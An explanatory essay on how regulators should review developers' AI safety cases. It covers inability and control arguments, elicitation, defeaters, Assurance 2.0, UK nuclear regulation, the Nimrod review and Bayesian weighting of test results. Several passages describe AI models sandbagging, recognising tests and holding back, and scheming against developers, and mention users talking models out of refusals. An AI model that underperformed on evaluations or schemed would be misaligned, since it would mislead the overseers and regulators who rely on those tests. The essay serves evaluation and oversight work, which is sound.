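# Standards for reviewing AI safety cases: how regulators should weigh a developer's evidence

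## What a safety case is and what its reviewer must decide

A safety case is a written argument in which a developer uses evidence to show that its system is safe enough for a specified use in a specified setting. The developer writes it before a major decision, such as whether to build a plant or release a product. A reviewer examines the case, and a decision-maker, such as a board of directors or a regulator, uses both the case and the review to decide. Sometimes the regulator is both reviewer and decision-maker.

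*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal start of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. They have since spread to other fields, including healthcare and the safety of high-rise buildings. Before safety cases, companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport showed that they were safe by following design rules, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024). After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules gave a company little reason to examine its own system as a whole. Under a safety case, the reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly think safety cases are effective, but there is little empirical evidence that they are. Critics say that they create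 false assurance, because a good case is very hard to write and hard to review.

The version of the safety case used for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most capable in existence, comes from two 2024 papers, one by Buhl and colleagues and the other by Clymer and colleagues. The definition that opens this section paraphrases the one in the Buhl paper. Two international documents on AI safety, the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, base their definitions of safety cases on these two papers.

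### The parts of a case

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. Other writers prefer to talk about claims, but the two vocabularies are reasonably compatible when applied to an example.

Suppose a developer wants to offer a new model to the public through its website and has to show that the model will not help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. The safety case must first define its scope, the setting in which its claims hold. Here, the public can use the model only through the website, the company keeps the underlying model file to itself, and the case expires after a year or after any substantial retraining. The top claim is that, within this scope, the model poses no unacceptable risk of this kind. The case must also define "unacceptable". In a separate illustration, Buhl and colleagues define it as a chance of one in ten million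 or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths.

No test measures a number like that directly. So the developer breaks the top claim into sub-claims that somebody can investigate:

- To be of real help with the virus, a model would have to manage certain steps, such as working out why a laboratory procedure failed.
- This model cannot manage those steps.
- Users will not find a cheap way, after release, to make it manage them.

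The argument is the reasoning that leads from each piece of evidence to its sub-claim, and from these sub-claims to the top claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a bridge between what people know or assume and what they want to establish. The evidence for the second sub-claim is a report from testers who tried and failed to make the model do the steps.

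A case like this relies on an inability argument, which claims that the model could not do the harm even if it or its user tried. A developer can also argue that safeguards would stop a capable model from doing harm (control), that the model reliably does no harm although it could (trustworthiness), or that other AI systems have checked it (deference). Buhl and colleagues expected early cases to rely on inability, mainly because people already had some idea of how to test for it. They expected the argument to stop working as models grew more capable.

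They also require the top claim to be about the outcome, that the system is safe enough. A developer who writes "we tested the model with the best available techniques" has described its work but has not yet made a safety case. The work still matters lower in the argument, because it determines how much anyone can learn about the model from the testers' report.

### Why a model might fail a test it could pass

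The example depends on inferring that the model cannot do something because testers tried and failed to make it do so. In most engineering, a system's design would also provide evidence for such a claim. But Lee and colleagues point out that developers do not build an AI model's capabilities line by line to a specification; they discover them after training. The claim therefore depends heavily on the test, which can find no problem for reasons that have little to do with the model's limits.

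Poor elicitation can make a model look less capable than it is. Elicitation is the effort testers put into bringing out a model's best performance, such as rewording a question that failed, giving the model software tools, letting it work in stages, or training it further on the task. A model that fails when given a bare question may succeed with this help, and users will supply it after release if the testers did not. Buhl and colleagues allow for this in their illustration, where the developer adds a safety margin for a year of expected improvement in prompting and in the software around the model. Refusals can also mislead testers, because a model that declines to answer may still be able to, and users have often found it easy to talk models out of refusing.

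The other reason is sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability in a test. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes it as "intentionally underperforming" and lists it among the areas where the company was still working out how to test. Poor elicitation and sandbagging both leave the score too low, but they need different remedies. More time and better tools will usually help with poor elicitation. They may do nothing about a model that recognises a test and holds back, so testers also need checks aimed at that behaviour. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute say that both problems come up repeatedly when they try to sketch a case.

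People who write and review safety cases call worries like these defeaters. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, or to doubt the step from the evidence to the claim. If an outside researcher gets the model to troubleshoot the laboratory procedure, that is a defeater of the second sub-claim, because it shows the sub-claim is false. If the testers counted refusals as failures, that is a defeater of the step. The report may be accurate, and the model may in fact be unable to do the task, but the report no longer gives much reason to think so. Buhl and colleagues note that developers rarely prove a claim in a safety case with certainty. Evidence gives some reason to believe the claim, and a defeater can override that reason.

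### Two days or two months

Now take two versions of the testers' report.

In the first, two employees spend two days asking the model about the laboratory steps in its ordinary chat window. The model refuses to answer most of the questions and answers the rest badly. The employees record that it completed none of the steps.

In the second, the company brings in outside virologists, who work with its staff for two months. They rephrase questions that get no useful answer, give the model search and analysis tools, and repeat the tests on a copy that engineers have retrained not to refuse. When the model fails, somebody reads its working to find out why. They too record that it completed none of the steps.

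A safety case can report both results in the same words. But a model with the dangerous ability could easily have got through the two days without showing it. Getting through the two months would have been harder, so a clean result from the longer test is better evidence that the ability is absent. Duration is only a rough guide to the strength of the evidence, since the two employees could have spent two months on the same questions and learned hardly anything more. The strength depends on who tested what, how hard they tried, which methods they used and what checks were in place. The longer test answers the defeater about refusals and weakens the one about tools, but unless the testers looked for it, the model may still have recognised the tests and held back.

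Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older field of safety engineering, object to the pattern behind both versions. Frontier AI developers, they say, present a system as safe because they found nothing wrong with it just before release. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and testing an engine by firing birds at it is one step among many. On this view, the developer in the example should also be able to point to earlier work, such as changes in training that limit what the model learns about dangerous biology.

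Precautions taken before or during training seem to strengthen a developer's case that its model lacks a dangerous ability. But if capabilities come to light only after training, these precautions make the ability less likely without showing that it is absent. Somebody still has to test the model, and the reviewer still has to judge how strong the resulting evidence is.

### Safety cases in use

Developers today mostly produce something less complete than a full safety case. Anthropic researchers who drafted safety cases in 2024 called them sketches and thought a complete one could easily run to hundreds of pages. The company now publishes risk reports, which assess the risks its models pose and serve many of the same purposes as a safety case. The independent evaluator METR has reviewed these reports.

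Google DeepMind argued in a 2025 safety case that its models were unable to scheme, meaning to covertly pursue their own aims against their developers' intentions. Outside reviewers later examined the case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). DeepMind claimed that scheming could not lead to severe harm in any internal use at the company or at Google. According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), the argument for this claim assumed some oversight, so what DeepMind called an inability case was arguably a control case, which depends on scheming being caught. The distinction matters to anyone who wants to rely on the case elsewhere, because a control case, unlike an inability case, holds only where someone is overseeing the model.

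In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be difficult to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that OpenAI also wanted several senior managers to review each case, each with the power to veto the run.

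By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. It described models moving from research to use by employees to release outside the company, with a safety review required before each move. An internal advisory group may take part in these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. So the people who pass or stop a model all belong to OpenAI or its foundation. Whether a government should have a role is unsettled. The company's leaders have since proposed that developers prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to cross a set capability threshold, but InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that they left open how anyone would enforce this.

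### What the reviewer has to decide

In the virus example, the safety case would go to a reviewer from outside the company. Buhl and colleagues would have her check whether the sub-claims imply the top claim and whether the evidence supports the sub-claims. They suggest that she assess the evidence by judging its relevance and strength and repeating a selection of the tests.

The reviewer can check the logic by reading the safety case, but repeating the tests is of limited help. If she reruns the two employees' questions from the two-day version, the model will very likely fail them again, which would confirm that the result is genuine but not show whether the questions were any good. To judge what the result is worth, she has to know which process produced it, and she depends for that on the developer, who has an interest in her answer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes this worry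 as companies "grading their own homework". Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that much of the testing still takes place inside the companies, and that Anthropic considers the design of a safety test as important as its result.

To tell two days from two months, an outsider can read what the developer has written about its methods, ask to inspect the work on site, or give the testers a model with a known flaw and see whether they find it. Each method has limits, and access is already in dispute. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let staff from four outside organisations work as embedded assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the company's description of the arrangement as "complementing our safety cases". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State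 Public Radio that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of them seemed free to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expected to deepen the arrangement.

Once the reviewer has assessed the evidence, she must decide what to do with her findings. Safety cases are usually pictured as leading to a whole-case verdict, with only two options. Buhl and colleagues describe a safety case as an input to "go/no go" decisions, and in the AI Security Institute's outline of the procedure, the reviewer either approves the case or sends it back. The alternative is graded weight, where she judges on a scale how strongly each piece of evidence supports its claim and passes that judgement on. Buhl and colleagues leave some room for this, since they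 ask the developer to state its confidence in every claim and the reviewer to consider how far the evidence supports it.

A reviewer who gives one verdict on the whole case must either reject it because of the two-day report or accept the report along with everything else. If she grades the evidence for each sub-claim, she can write that the first is well supported and the second barely at all, but the regulator must still allow or refuse the release.

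## Judging a safety case as a whole or giving its evidence weight

The simplest argument for a whole-case verdict is that release is a yes-or-no decision. A regulator who receives a set of grades still has to turn them into one answer, probably with less technical knowledge than the reviewer and less time with the evidence. On this view, the reviewer should combine the grades herself and sign the verdict.

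A verdict also keeps the burden of proof on the developer, because if its case falls short, the starting assumption that its system is unsafe still stands. Grades can shift that burden to the regulator. A company whose testing earns a "moderate" may treat it as partial success and ask the regulator to show what harm the missing part could do.

Claims also depend on each other, so one unanswered defeater can make an argument fail however good the rest of it is. In the virus example, the top claim holds only if every sub-claim is true. If an outside researcher finds a prompt that gets the released model through every step, the top claim fails, even if the evidence for the model's inability in tests is excellent.

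### Indefeasibility

Robin Bloomfield, of the safety consultancy Adelard and City, University of London, and John Rushby, of the research institute SRI International, have developed Assurance 2.0, a very demanding method for judging a case as a whole. It covers assurance cases, which include safety cases and similar arguments about security and other critical properties.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, require a case to be indefeasible, a term from epistemology. A case is indefeasible when its authors have searched thoroughly for doubts, have dealt with the ones they found, and are confident that no credible doubt remains that would change the decision. This does not require certainty, because some doubts always remain, and the case's authors may accept them if somebody has examined each one and consciously decided that it does not matter. Even one known doubt that nobody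 has dealt with makes the case defeasible. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022) also uses the standard as a stopping rule, which tells developers and reviewers when they have done enough.

To meet it, the reasoning has to be deductive, meaning that if the sub-claims are true, the claim above them must be true as well. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, argue that if the sub-claims only "strongly suggest" the conclusion, either the reasoning is fallacious or a sub-claim is missing. In the virus example, the developer has shown that the model fails at certain laboratory steps, but the conclusion also depends on those steps being the only ones where a model could give real help. The developer therefore has to add the missing claim that its list of steps is complete and support it, perhaps by showing that competent people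 drew up the list using an accepted method.

Test results need different treatment, because no test result logically guarantees a claim about what a model can do. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish a claim about "something measured", such as "the model completed none of the steps in our tests", from a claim about "something useful", such as "the model cannot complete the steps". The argument needs the useful claim. The two-day report and the two-month report support the same measurement equally well but differ in how far they support the useful claim. The reviewer weighs the evidence for the useful claim, for instance by asking how much more probable the result is if the claim is true than if it is false, and accepts the claim once the weight crosses a threshold. Even this strict verdict therefore depends on a judgment of degree, which the final answer does not show.

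Bloomfield and Rushby call a case sound when its reasoning is deductive and every useful claim has crossed its threshold. An open defeater makes the case unsound because the claim it challenges becomes "unsupported", as does every claim that depends on it, up to the top. They deliberately do not mark those claims false. If the defeater is right, the developer's argument fails, but that does not show that the system is dangerous.

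The developer can refute the defeater, change the case or the system, or accept the defeater as a residual doubt if the risk is small enough. Bloomfield and Rushby do use a scale for residual doubts. A doubt is significant if its risk is above the threshold for concern, and the developer must then remove or reduce it. A minor doubt falls below the threshold, but many minor doubts together could matter. In their example, a software check leaves some questions for people to settle by hand, and ten such questions might be acceptable but a hundred might not.

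They wrote this mainly for systems such as flight controls and nuclear plants, whose designers can explain why each part is there. In their 2022 report, they warn that it may be impossible to find such reasons after the fact for systems that use machine learning, because these lack the necessary structure and design. As an alternative, they mention placing the component in an architecture where it needs little or no trust, which for frontier AI would look like a control argument. But an inability case for a frontier model might well fail their standard whatever the developer did. Refusing every such case could still be the right decision, but the regulator would not learn from it which developers had done better work.

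### What a pass mark discards

Suppose one company sends the regulator an almost empty file, and another sends the two-month report but has not checked whether its model recognised the tests. Both fail, although the second may be a few weeks' work away from passing and the first has hardly begun. A pass-or-fail verdict doesn't record that difference, which a regulator would want to know when deciding where to send its staff or which model to worry about if somebody steals it.

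A pass mark also gives some developers little reason to keep testing. A company far below the mark may decide that more testing is pointless because it would still fail, and a company just above it gains nothing from testing further. If reviewers graded the evidence instead, an extra month of good testing would show in the grade wherever the company started. But this would encourage testing only if somebody acted on the grades. A developer that can release the same system on the same date with a "moderate" grade as with a "strong" one has little reason to pay for the improvement.

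Bloomfield and Rushby accept much of the argument. They write that soundness "lacks graduation". If a developer lowers the threshold for evidence in a sound case and does less testing to match, the case is still sound, but everyone should be less confident in its top claim. A weaker case may be good enough for a less critical system, and the developer of a more critical system would like to show what its extra spending has bought. They therefore add a measure of confidence, which they calculate only for sound cases.

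In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to a safety case about the misuse of a model for cyberattacks. They chose this method because it was among the most developed for quantifying confidence. They hoped mainly to compare arguments, since knowing that one is stronger than another could help with a release decision even if nobody trusts the absolute figure. They left open whether the figure justifies the work of producing it. They also cite a study of 19 practitioners in which at most two named Assurance 2.0 as a method they used to gain confidence, so regulators cannot assume that a trained workforce exists.

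### Whether good evidence can make up for a fatal gap

The main objection to grading is that it lets a developer make up for a fatal gap with good paperwork elsewhere. Whether it does depends on how the reviewer uses the grades.

Suppose a safety case makes five claims, all of which must be true for the system to be safe. A reviewer is 95% confident in each of four claims and 10% confident in the fifth. If the claims are independent, she should multiply these figures, which gives about an 8% chance that all five are true. Averaging them gives 78%, which is meaningless because high confidence in four claims cannot make up for low confidence in the fifth.

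Multiplying doesn't fully deal with the objection, because the developer can game the score by deleting the weak claim from the case. The product of the other four is 81%. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that in their own method, cutting any branch out of an argument raises the calculated confidence at the top. They answer that the remaining claims no longer imply the conclusion, unless the branch was redundant. A reviewer will notice this only by checking the logic, because the score itself goes up.

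Counting answered objections fails in a similar way. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes Baconian probability, which records how many of the objections to a case, called defeaters, have been resolved. A case with four of its five defeaters resolved scores 4|5 whether the remaining one is trivial or fatal, and the developer could raise the score to 14|15 by adding ten easy defeaters and resolving them.

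More elaborate methods have not done much better. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposals for calculating confidence in assurance cases and got implausible results from every one by changing the proposers' own examples. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that these methods use a single number to represent both whether the argument holds together and how strong it is. They therefore check soundness first. In August 2025 they also stopped recommending the two formulas from their 2024 paper for general use, one of which multiplies confidence while the other adds up doubts. The replacement, in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, accounts for how far the sub-claims depend on one another.

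So the objection is a good reason not to reduce a safety case to a total score. It is much weaker against a reviewer who first looks for gaps in the logic and then reports a separate grade for each claim.

### How the UK nuclear regulator decides

Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), decides whether to grant permission based on safety cases, which its inspectors assess using a set of Safety Assessment Principles. In *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft that revises the 2014 edition, ONR asks inspectors to put the overall balance of safety ahead of rigid compliance with each principle. They should look harder where the risk is greater, and consider novelty, uncertainty and the operator's record. The legal requirement to reduce risks "as low as reasonably practicable" is also a matter of degree.

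In *Guidance on Mechanics of Assessment*, Dallas (2022) explains to ONR inspectors how to assess a submission. They seldom read all of it. They review the main claims and arguments broadly, then sample the details, mostly where the subject is important, new or uncertain. Dallas particularly recommends the "deep thin slice", in which an inspector follows one narrow topic through the references to the underlying data. An inspector who is short of time should take fewer samples but examine each in the same depth. If she finds a weakness, she should assume that it occurs elsewhere and look for it. A reviewer of the virus case could do the same with a single laboratory step, reading every prompt, every answer and the reasons for every score.

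Dallas also wants inspectors to list what they expect from a submission before reading much of it, and then compare their list with the operator's. He considers this especially good at revealing omissions, which are often the most serious faults. It would also catch a developer that had deleted its weakest claim.

An inspector may accept an operator's unsupported assurance if the safety case would stand without it, or in some other circumstances, such as when a competent person is stating a plain fact. If the assurance is central to the case, the operator must supply evidence, even if that means repeating the original work. ONR's guide *Safety cases* also lists inappropriate "trade-offs" among the symptoms of a poor case, such as relying too heavily on probability arguments to make up for missing engineering evidence.

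At the end, the inspector rates the submission Green, Amber or Red, choosing the best overall fit. She recommends consent for Green, considers withholding it for Amber, which means a significant shortfall, and withholds it for Red. She rates the submission as the operator formally sent it, so the operator gets no credit for improvements that ONR had to prompt.

ONR therefore makes a yes-or-no decision and also grades the submission as a whole. The grade mainly determines how ONR responds to the submission's faults, and does not record how strongly each piece of evidence supports its claim. Inspectors also judge submissions largely by comparing them with "relevant good practice", meaning methods that earlier assessments have accepted. Reviewers of frontier AI have far fewer accepted methods to compare against, so they would have to rely more on their own judgement of whether a test was good.

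### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel ignited on an exposed hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The government commissioned the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) he called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

The manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team drew up the Nimrod safety case, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages from Haddon-Cave's review quoted in the London Review of Books article *Normalisation of Deviance*. But the safety case missed the key dangers. Many of those involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Haddon-Cave concludes, in a passage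 reproduced in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

ONR's guide for inspectors reprints his list of common faults. He complained of safety cases so long that nobody could use them, of consultants who wrote about aircraft they might never have seen, and of authors who gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Operators at the Nimrod's base did not know that the original safety case existed.

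He also criticised audits that examined the process behind a safety case and ignored its substance. That criticism is a problem for anyone who wants to weigh evidence by the process that produced it. A reviewer who credited the Nimrod case for its budget, duration and independent adviser would have rated it too highly. She needs to ask whether the work was likely to find the particular danger. For the Nimrod, that means asking whether anybody would have noticed that fuel could leak onto a hot pipe. In the virus example, she needs to ask the same question about the two months and the virologists.

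This history counts just as much against judging a safety case as a whole. In a 2017 speech, *Zen and safety cases*, Haddon-Cave described a culture of "paper safety" and a large amount of paperwork in which the aircraft was declared safe when it clearly was not. He had recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases". Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases.

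### Authors who look for confirmation

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that engineers asked to show that a system is safe will tend to seek evidence that it is, and to read doubtful evidence in its favour. They would look in different places if they were asked how the system could hurt somebody. Haddon-Cave made much the same complaint when he called some safety cases self-fulfilling prophecies. This bias is a problem for both verdicts and grades, because a reviewer can assess everything in the file correctly and still not know what the company never looked for.

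Bloomfield and Rushby regard this bias as a natural concern with assurance cases. Outside reviewers help, they say, if they are good, but their reviews usually come late and only occasionally. So they ask the people writing the case to challenge their own argument throughout. The writers must search for defeaters, record each one and their answer to it, and consider how well each piece of evidence would fit the opposite claim. A company can also have a different team write a countercase, which argues that the top claim is false. This is easier than writing the original case because one strong defeater is enough.

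This answers part of the objection, because it gives somebody the job of looking for problems and gives the reviewer a record to check. She should be suspicious if the record contains no serious defeaters. But authors who want a particular answer can write weak objections and then rebut them. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in 2024 that the systematic use of defeaters was new and needed further evaluation. A countercase written by people who gain nothing from the release seems more promising than a list of doubts from the people who wrote the case.

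In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins and colleagues apply the worry about paper safety to frontier AI. Their main complaint, described above, is that developers justify a model only once it is finished. They also criticize how people build safety cases. For example, one published framework for cyber risk puts evidence directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel attack, with no argument for why the evidence establishes the claim. In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, the framework goes straight from something measured to something useful.

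They also object to a proposal for a separate "pretraining safety case", because decisions at one stage of development affect the risks at another. That is a fair warning to anyone who grades claims one at a time, since two claims can each look well supported while their interaction is dangerous. They are also right that the safety record of nuclear power and aviation, which papers on AI safety cases appeal to, is no evidence for AI developers who adopt the name without the methods.

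Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, has a more basic objection. Feakins and colleagues report that he thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that safety engineers see collecting evidence about risk throughout development as the purpose of a safety case. This is a defence of well-made safety cases, but it does not show that AI companies under commercial pressure will write them.

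Bloomfield and Rushby's figures for aviation show how much that earlier work can matter. An airliner's critical systems may fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion hours. If engineers know only that a system has run for some number of hours without failing, they can give it only about an even chance of running for as long again. Testing alone would take around 115,000 years to establish the required rate. But if engineers have good reason to be 95% confident that the system contains no critical faults, the same failure-free test lets them expect ten times as many hours without a critical failure.

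Those numbers don't transfer directly to a language model, but the same clean test result still deserves more weight when there were already good reasons to expect it. Feakins and colleagues give an example in which a developer cites controls during development, at release and afterwards to argue that it has dealt with two hazards, deceptive models and help with weapons of mass destruction. The example shows how to lay out such an argument, but a reviewer would still have to judge how much weight each control deserves.

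### Combining grades with a verdict

A reviewer can combine the two positions by grading the evidence for each claim, failing the case if any claim it depends on has a critical flaw, and otherwise judging whether the grades taken together are good enough. Bloomfield and Rushby already put soundness before degrees of confidence, and ONR insists on evidence for central matters before it consents.

To see how the rule works, take a fuller version of the virus case, with five claims:

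- The developer has identified every laboratory step where a model could give real help.
- The model cannot manage those steps.
- Users will not find a cheap way to make it manage them during the year the case covers.
- The underlying model file is secure against theft.
- The model on the website is the one the testers tested.

The evidence is strong for all of these claims except the one about what users will find, where the developer has written only that it considers such a discovery unlikely. Averaging the confidence figures used earlier gives 78%, so a regulator with a pass mark of 75% would allow the release. The case fails under the combined rule because the top claim does not follow without the unsupported one. A model that is harmless in January may be dangerous in June if somebody publishes a better way to prompt it.

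A plain whole-case verdict would also have failed this case, but the combined rule shows the regulator and the developer that four claims are well supported and what work is missing. The developer might hire skilled outsiders, give them the tools and time that a determined user would have, and find out whether they can get the model through the steps. If it does not change the model in the meantime, it need not redo the work on the other four claims. A company with five unsupported claims would also be refused, but would have a much longer list of work to do.

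The rule depends on deciding which claims are critical. A workable test is to remove a claim and check whether the conclusion still follows. Suppose the developer had good evidence for all five claims and added, without evidence, that its staff would spot anyone who tried to make the virus and close the account within a day. If the model cannot help anyone make the virus, the conclusion does not need this claim, so the reviewer can grade it as unsupported without rejecting the case. The developer should state in its argument which claims the conclusion needs before it sees the grades, because otherwise it could describe any claim that failed as optional.

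This approach still has a pass mark, because the reviewer has to decide how weak the evidence for a critical claim must be before the weakness counts as a critical flaw. A case that narrowly misses the mark will fail, but its grade will show how close it came. The reviewer can also set the mark according to the stakes, requiring stronger evidence for a claim about a deadly virus than for a claim about a nuisance.

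The reviewer needs to finish by judging the case as a whole, because a case can be too weak without having a fatal flaw. If she is 80% confident in each of five independent claims, she should be only about 33% confident that all five are true. Someone who looked only for critical flaws might pass that case. Because people have had trouble with the arithmetic, the reviewer should treat such a figure as a warning to look again rather than as a measurement.

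Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that reviewers finish with a "sentencing statement" that explains how they understand the system, what they think of the case and what they have decided. If the statement also grades each claim, the regulator gets both a verdict and the reasons for it, and can see whether a narrower, conditional release would avoid depending on a claim that failed.

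## How the strength of evidence depends on the process behind it

A reviewer grading the evidence for a claim has to judge how strongly a test result supports it. She can do this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The rule also explains why two reports with the same result can deserve very different grades.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose that before any testing, the reviewer in the virus example thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has the dangerous ability. Suppose also that a safe model has a 95% chance of a clean result, meaning that testing finds no problem. In the other 5% of cases, testers raise a false alarm, perhaps by mistaking a confident wrong answer for a right one.

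She then needs to know how probable the same clean result would be if the model were dangerous. That depends on the detection rate, the chance that the process finds a problem that is really there. A process that finds 30% of dangerous models gives the other 70% a clean result. The likelihood ratio compares the two probabilities:

likelihood ratio = P(clean if safe) ÷ P(clean if dangerous) = P(clean if safe) ÷ (1 − detection rate)

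Suppose the two-day test has a hypothetical detection rate of 30% and the two-month test a hypothetical rate of 90%. The likelihood ratio for a clean result is about 1.4 for the short test and 9.5 for the long one. Under Bayes' rule, the reviewer multiplies her odds by this ratio. If she starts at 9 to 1 in favour of safety, a clean two-day test moves her to about 12 to 1, which leaves a 7.6% chance of danger. A clean two-month test moves her to about 86 to 1, which leaves a 1.2% chance.

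The same calculation is easier to follow with 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous. Under either test, 855 of the 900 safe models get a clean result. The two-day test also gives a clean result to 70 dangerous models, so 70 of the 925 models with clean results are dangerous. With the two-month test, only 10 dangerous models get a clean result, out of 865 in total.

Thoroughness is therefore not evidence of safety. If the reviewer hears that virologists spent two months testing the model but has not yet seen their result, she should still put the chance of danger at 10%. She has learned only how much the result should change that estimate. The careful development work that Feakins and colleagues ask for changes the starting estimate instead. If it halves that estimate to 5%, the chance of danger remaining after a clean two-month test is also about half what it would have been.

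A weak process can still give strong evidence of danger. On the same figures, an alarm from the two-day test raises the chance of danger from 10% to 40%, and someone can then read what the model wrote to check whether the danger is real. If the two employees had got a correct protocol from the model, the test's short length would not weaken that evidence.

The reviewer should base her grade on the likelihood ratio, not on her final confidence. She can be 92% confident that the model is safe after the two-day test, but she was already 90% confident before it, so the test added little. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* makes the general point that a claim can look well supported because people already believed it, and that evidence should therefore be weighed by how much it changed their minds.

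A made-up software example from Bloomfield and Rushby shows that a final confidence figure can obscure how much a check strengthens the evidence. In their model, correct software passes its tests 98.5% of the time, but incorrect software also passes 33% of the time, partly because of a poor test oracle, the means by which testers decide whether the software's response was right. If the engineers first check that the specification is clear enough to derive good tests from, incorrect software passes only 13% of the time. The likelihood ratio rises from about 3 to about 7.5, but confidence in software that has passed rises only from 99.5% to 99.85%, because the model assumed from the start that the software was probably correct. Someone who looked only at the confidence figures might conclude that the check was hardly worth making.

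A detection rate also applies only to a particular kind of problem. The virologists might find 90% of the models that would help a skilful questioner but hardly any of the models that recognise a test and hold back. Their 90% rate would then be of very little use in judging whether a model is sandbagging. Reviewers can estimate the rate by planting known problems and counting how many the testers find, but the estimate holds only for problems like the ones they planted.

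### Doubt about what the testers really did

So far we have assumed that the reviewer knows which process produced the result. Usually she has only the developer's description, which may leave out that the virologists arrived late, or that the engineers never got the retrained copy of the model to work and the testers went back to the ordinary chat window.

Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that the two-month process was no better than the two-day one. A dangerous model then has a 22% chance of a clean result (80% of 10%, plus 20% of 70%), and a model with a clean result has a 2.5% chance of being dangerous instead of 1.2%.

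If the developer instead claims that its process catches every dangerous model, and the same 20% doubt applies, a dangerous model still has a 14% chance of passing. A clean result then leaves a 1.6% chance that the model is dangerous, which is higher than the chance left by a process confirmed to catch 90% of dangerous models.

| Process behind the clean result | Chance that a dangerous model passes | Likelihood ratio | Remaining chance of danger |
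|---|---|---|---|
| 30% detection, confirmed | 70% | 1.4 | 7.6% |
| 90% detection, confirmed | 10% | 9.5 | 1.2% |
| 90% detection claimed, 20% doubt | 22% | 4.3 | 2.5% |
| 100% detection claimed, 20% doubt | 14% | 6.8 | 1.6% |

Verifying a process can strengthen the evidence more than a claim to have made the process more thorough. Even if a developer in the third row invented a perfect test, which nobody knows how to do, its figure would be 1.6%. It could reach 1.2% by letting an outsider confirm the work it has already done. The outsider might instead find that the process was the weak one, and the regulator would then need to know that the correct figure is 7.6%.

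This ranking doesn't depend on the 10% starting figure. With these detection rates, a confirmed 90% process is better than a claimed perfect one whenever there is more than a one in seven chance that the process was really the weak one. If the reviewer has good reason to trust the developer and puts that chance at only 5%, better testing helps more than confirmation.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, made a similar argument about very small risks, such as the risk that a particle collider destroys the Earth. When a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, they point out, that is the chance if the report's argument is sound. The full probability has two parts:

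P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The risk of catastrophe from a flawed argument is then one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report, and refining the report's calculation will not reduce it. One in a thousand is not a pessimistic estimate of how often arguments go wrong. Ord and colleagues cite research suggesting that journals would retract between one and ten in every thousand biomedical papers if all of them received the same scrutiny as those in leading journals.

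This is a problem for a safety case with a very demanding top claim. In an example from Buhl and colleagues, a risk becomes unacceptable at one in ten million per year. With the figures in the last paragraph, the remaining risk would be ten times that threshold even if the argument, taken at face value, proved that the risk was zero. The developer would have to make a flaw in the argument less likely or add a second, independent argument.

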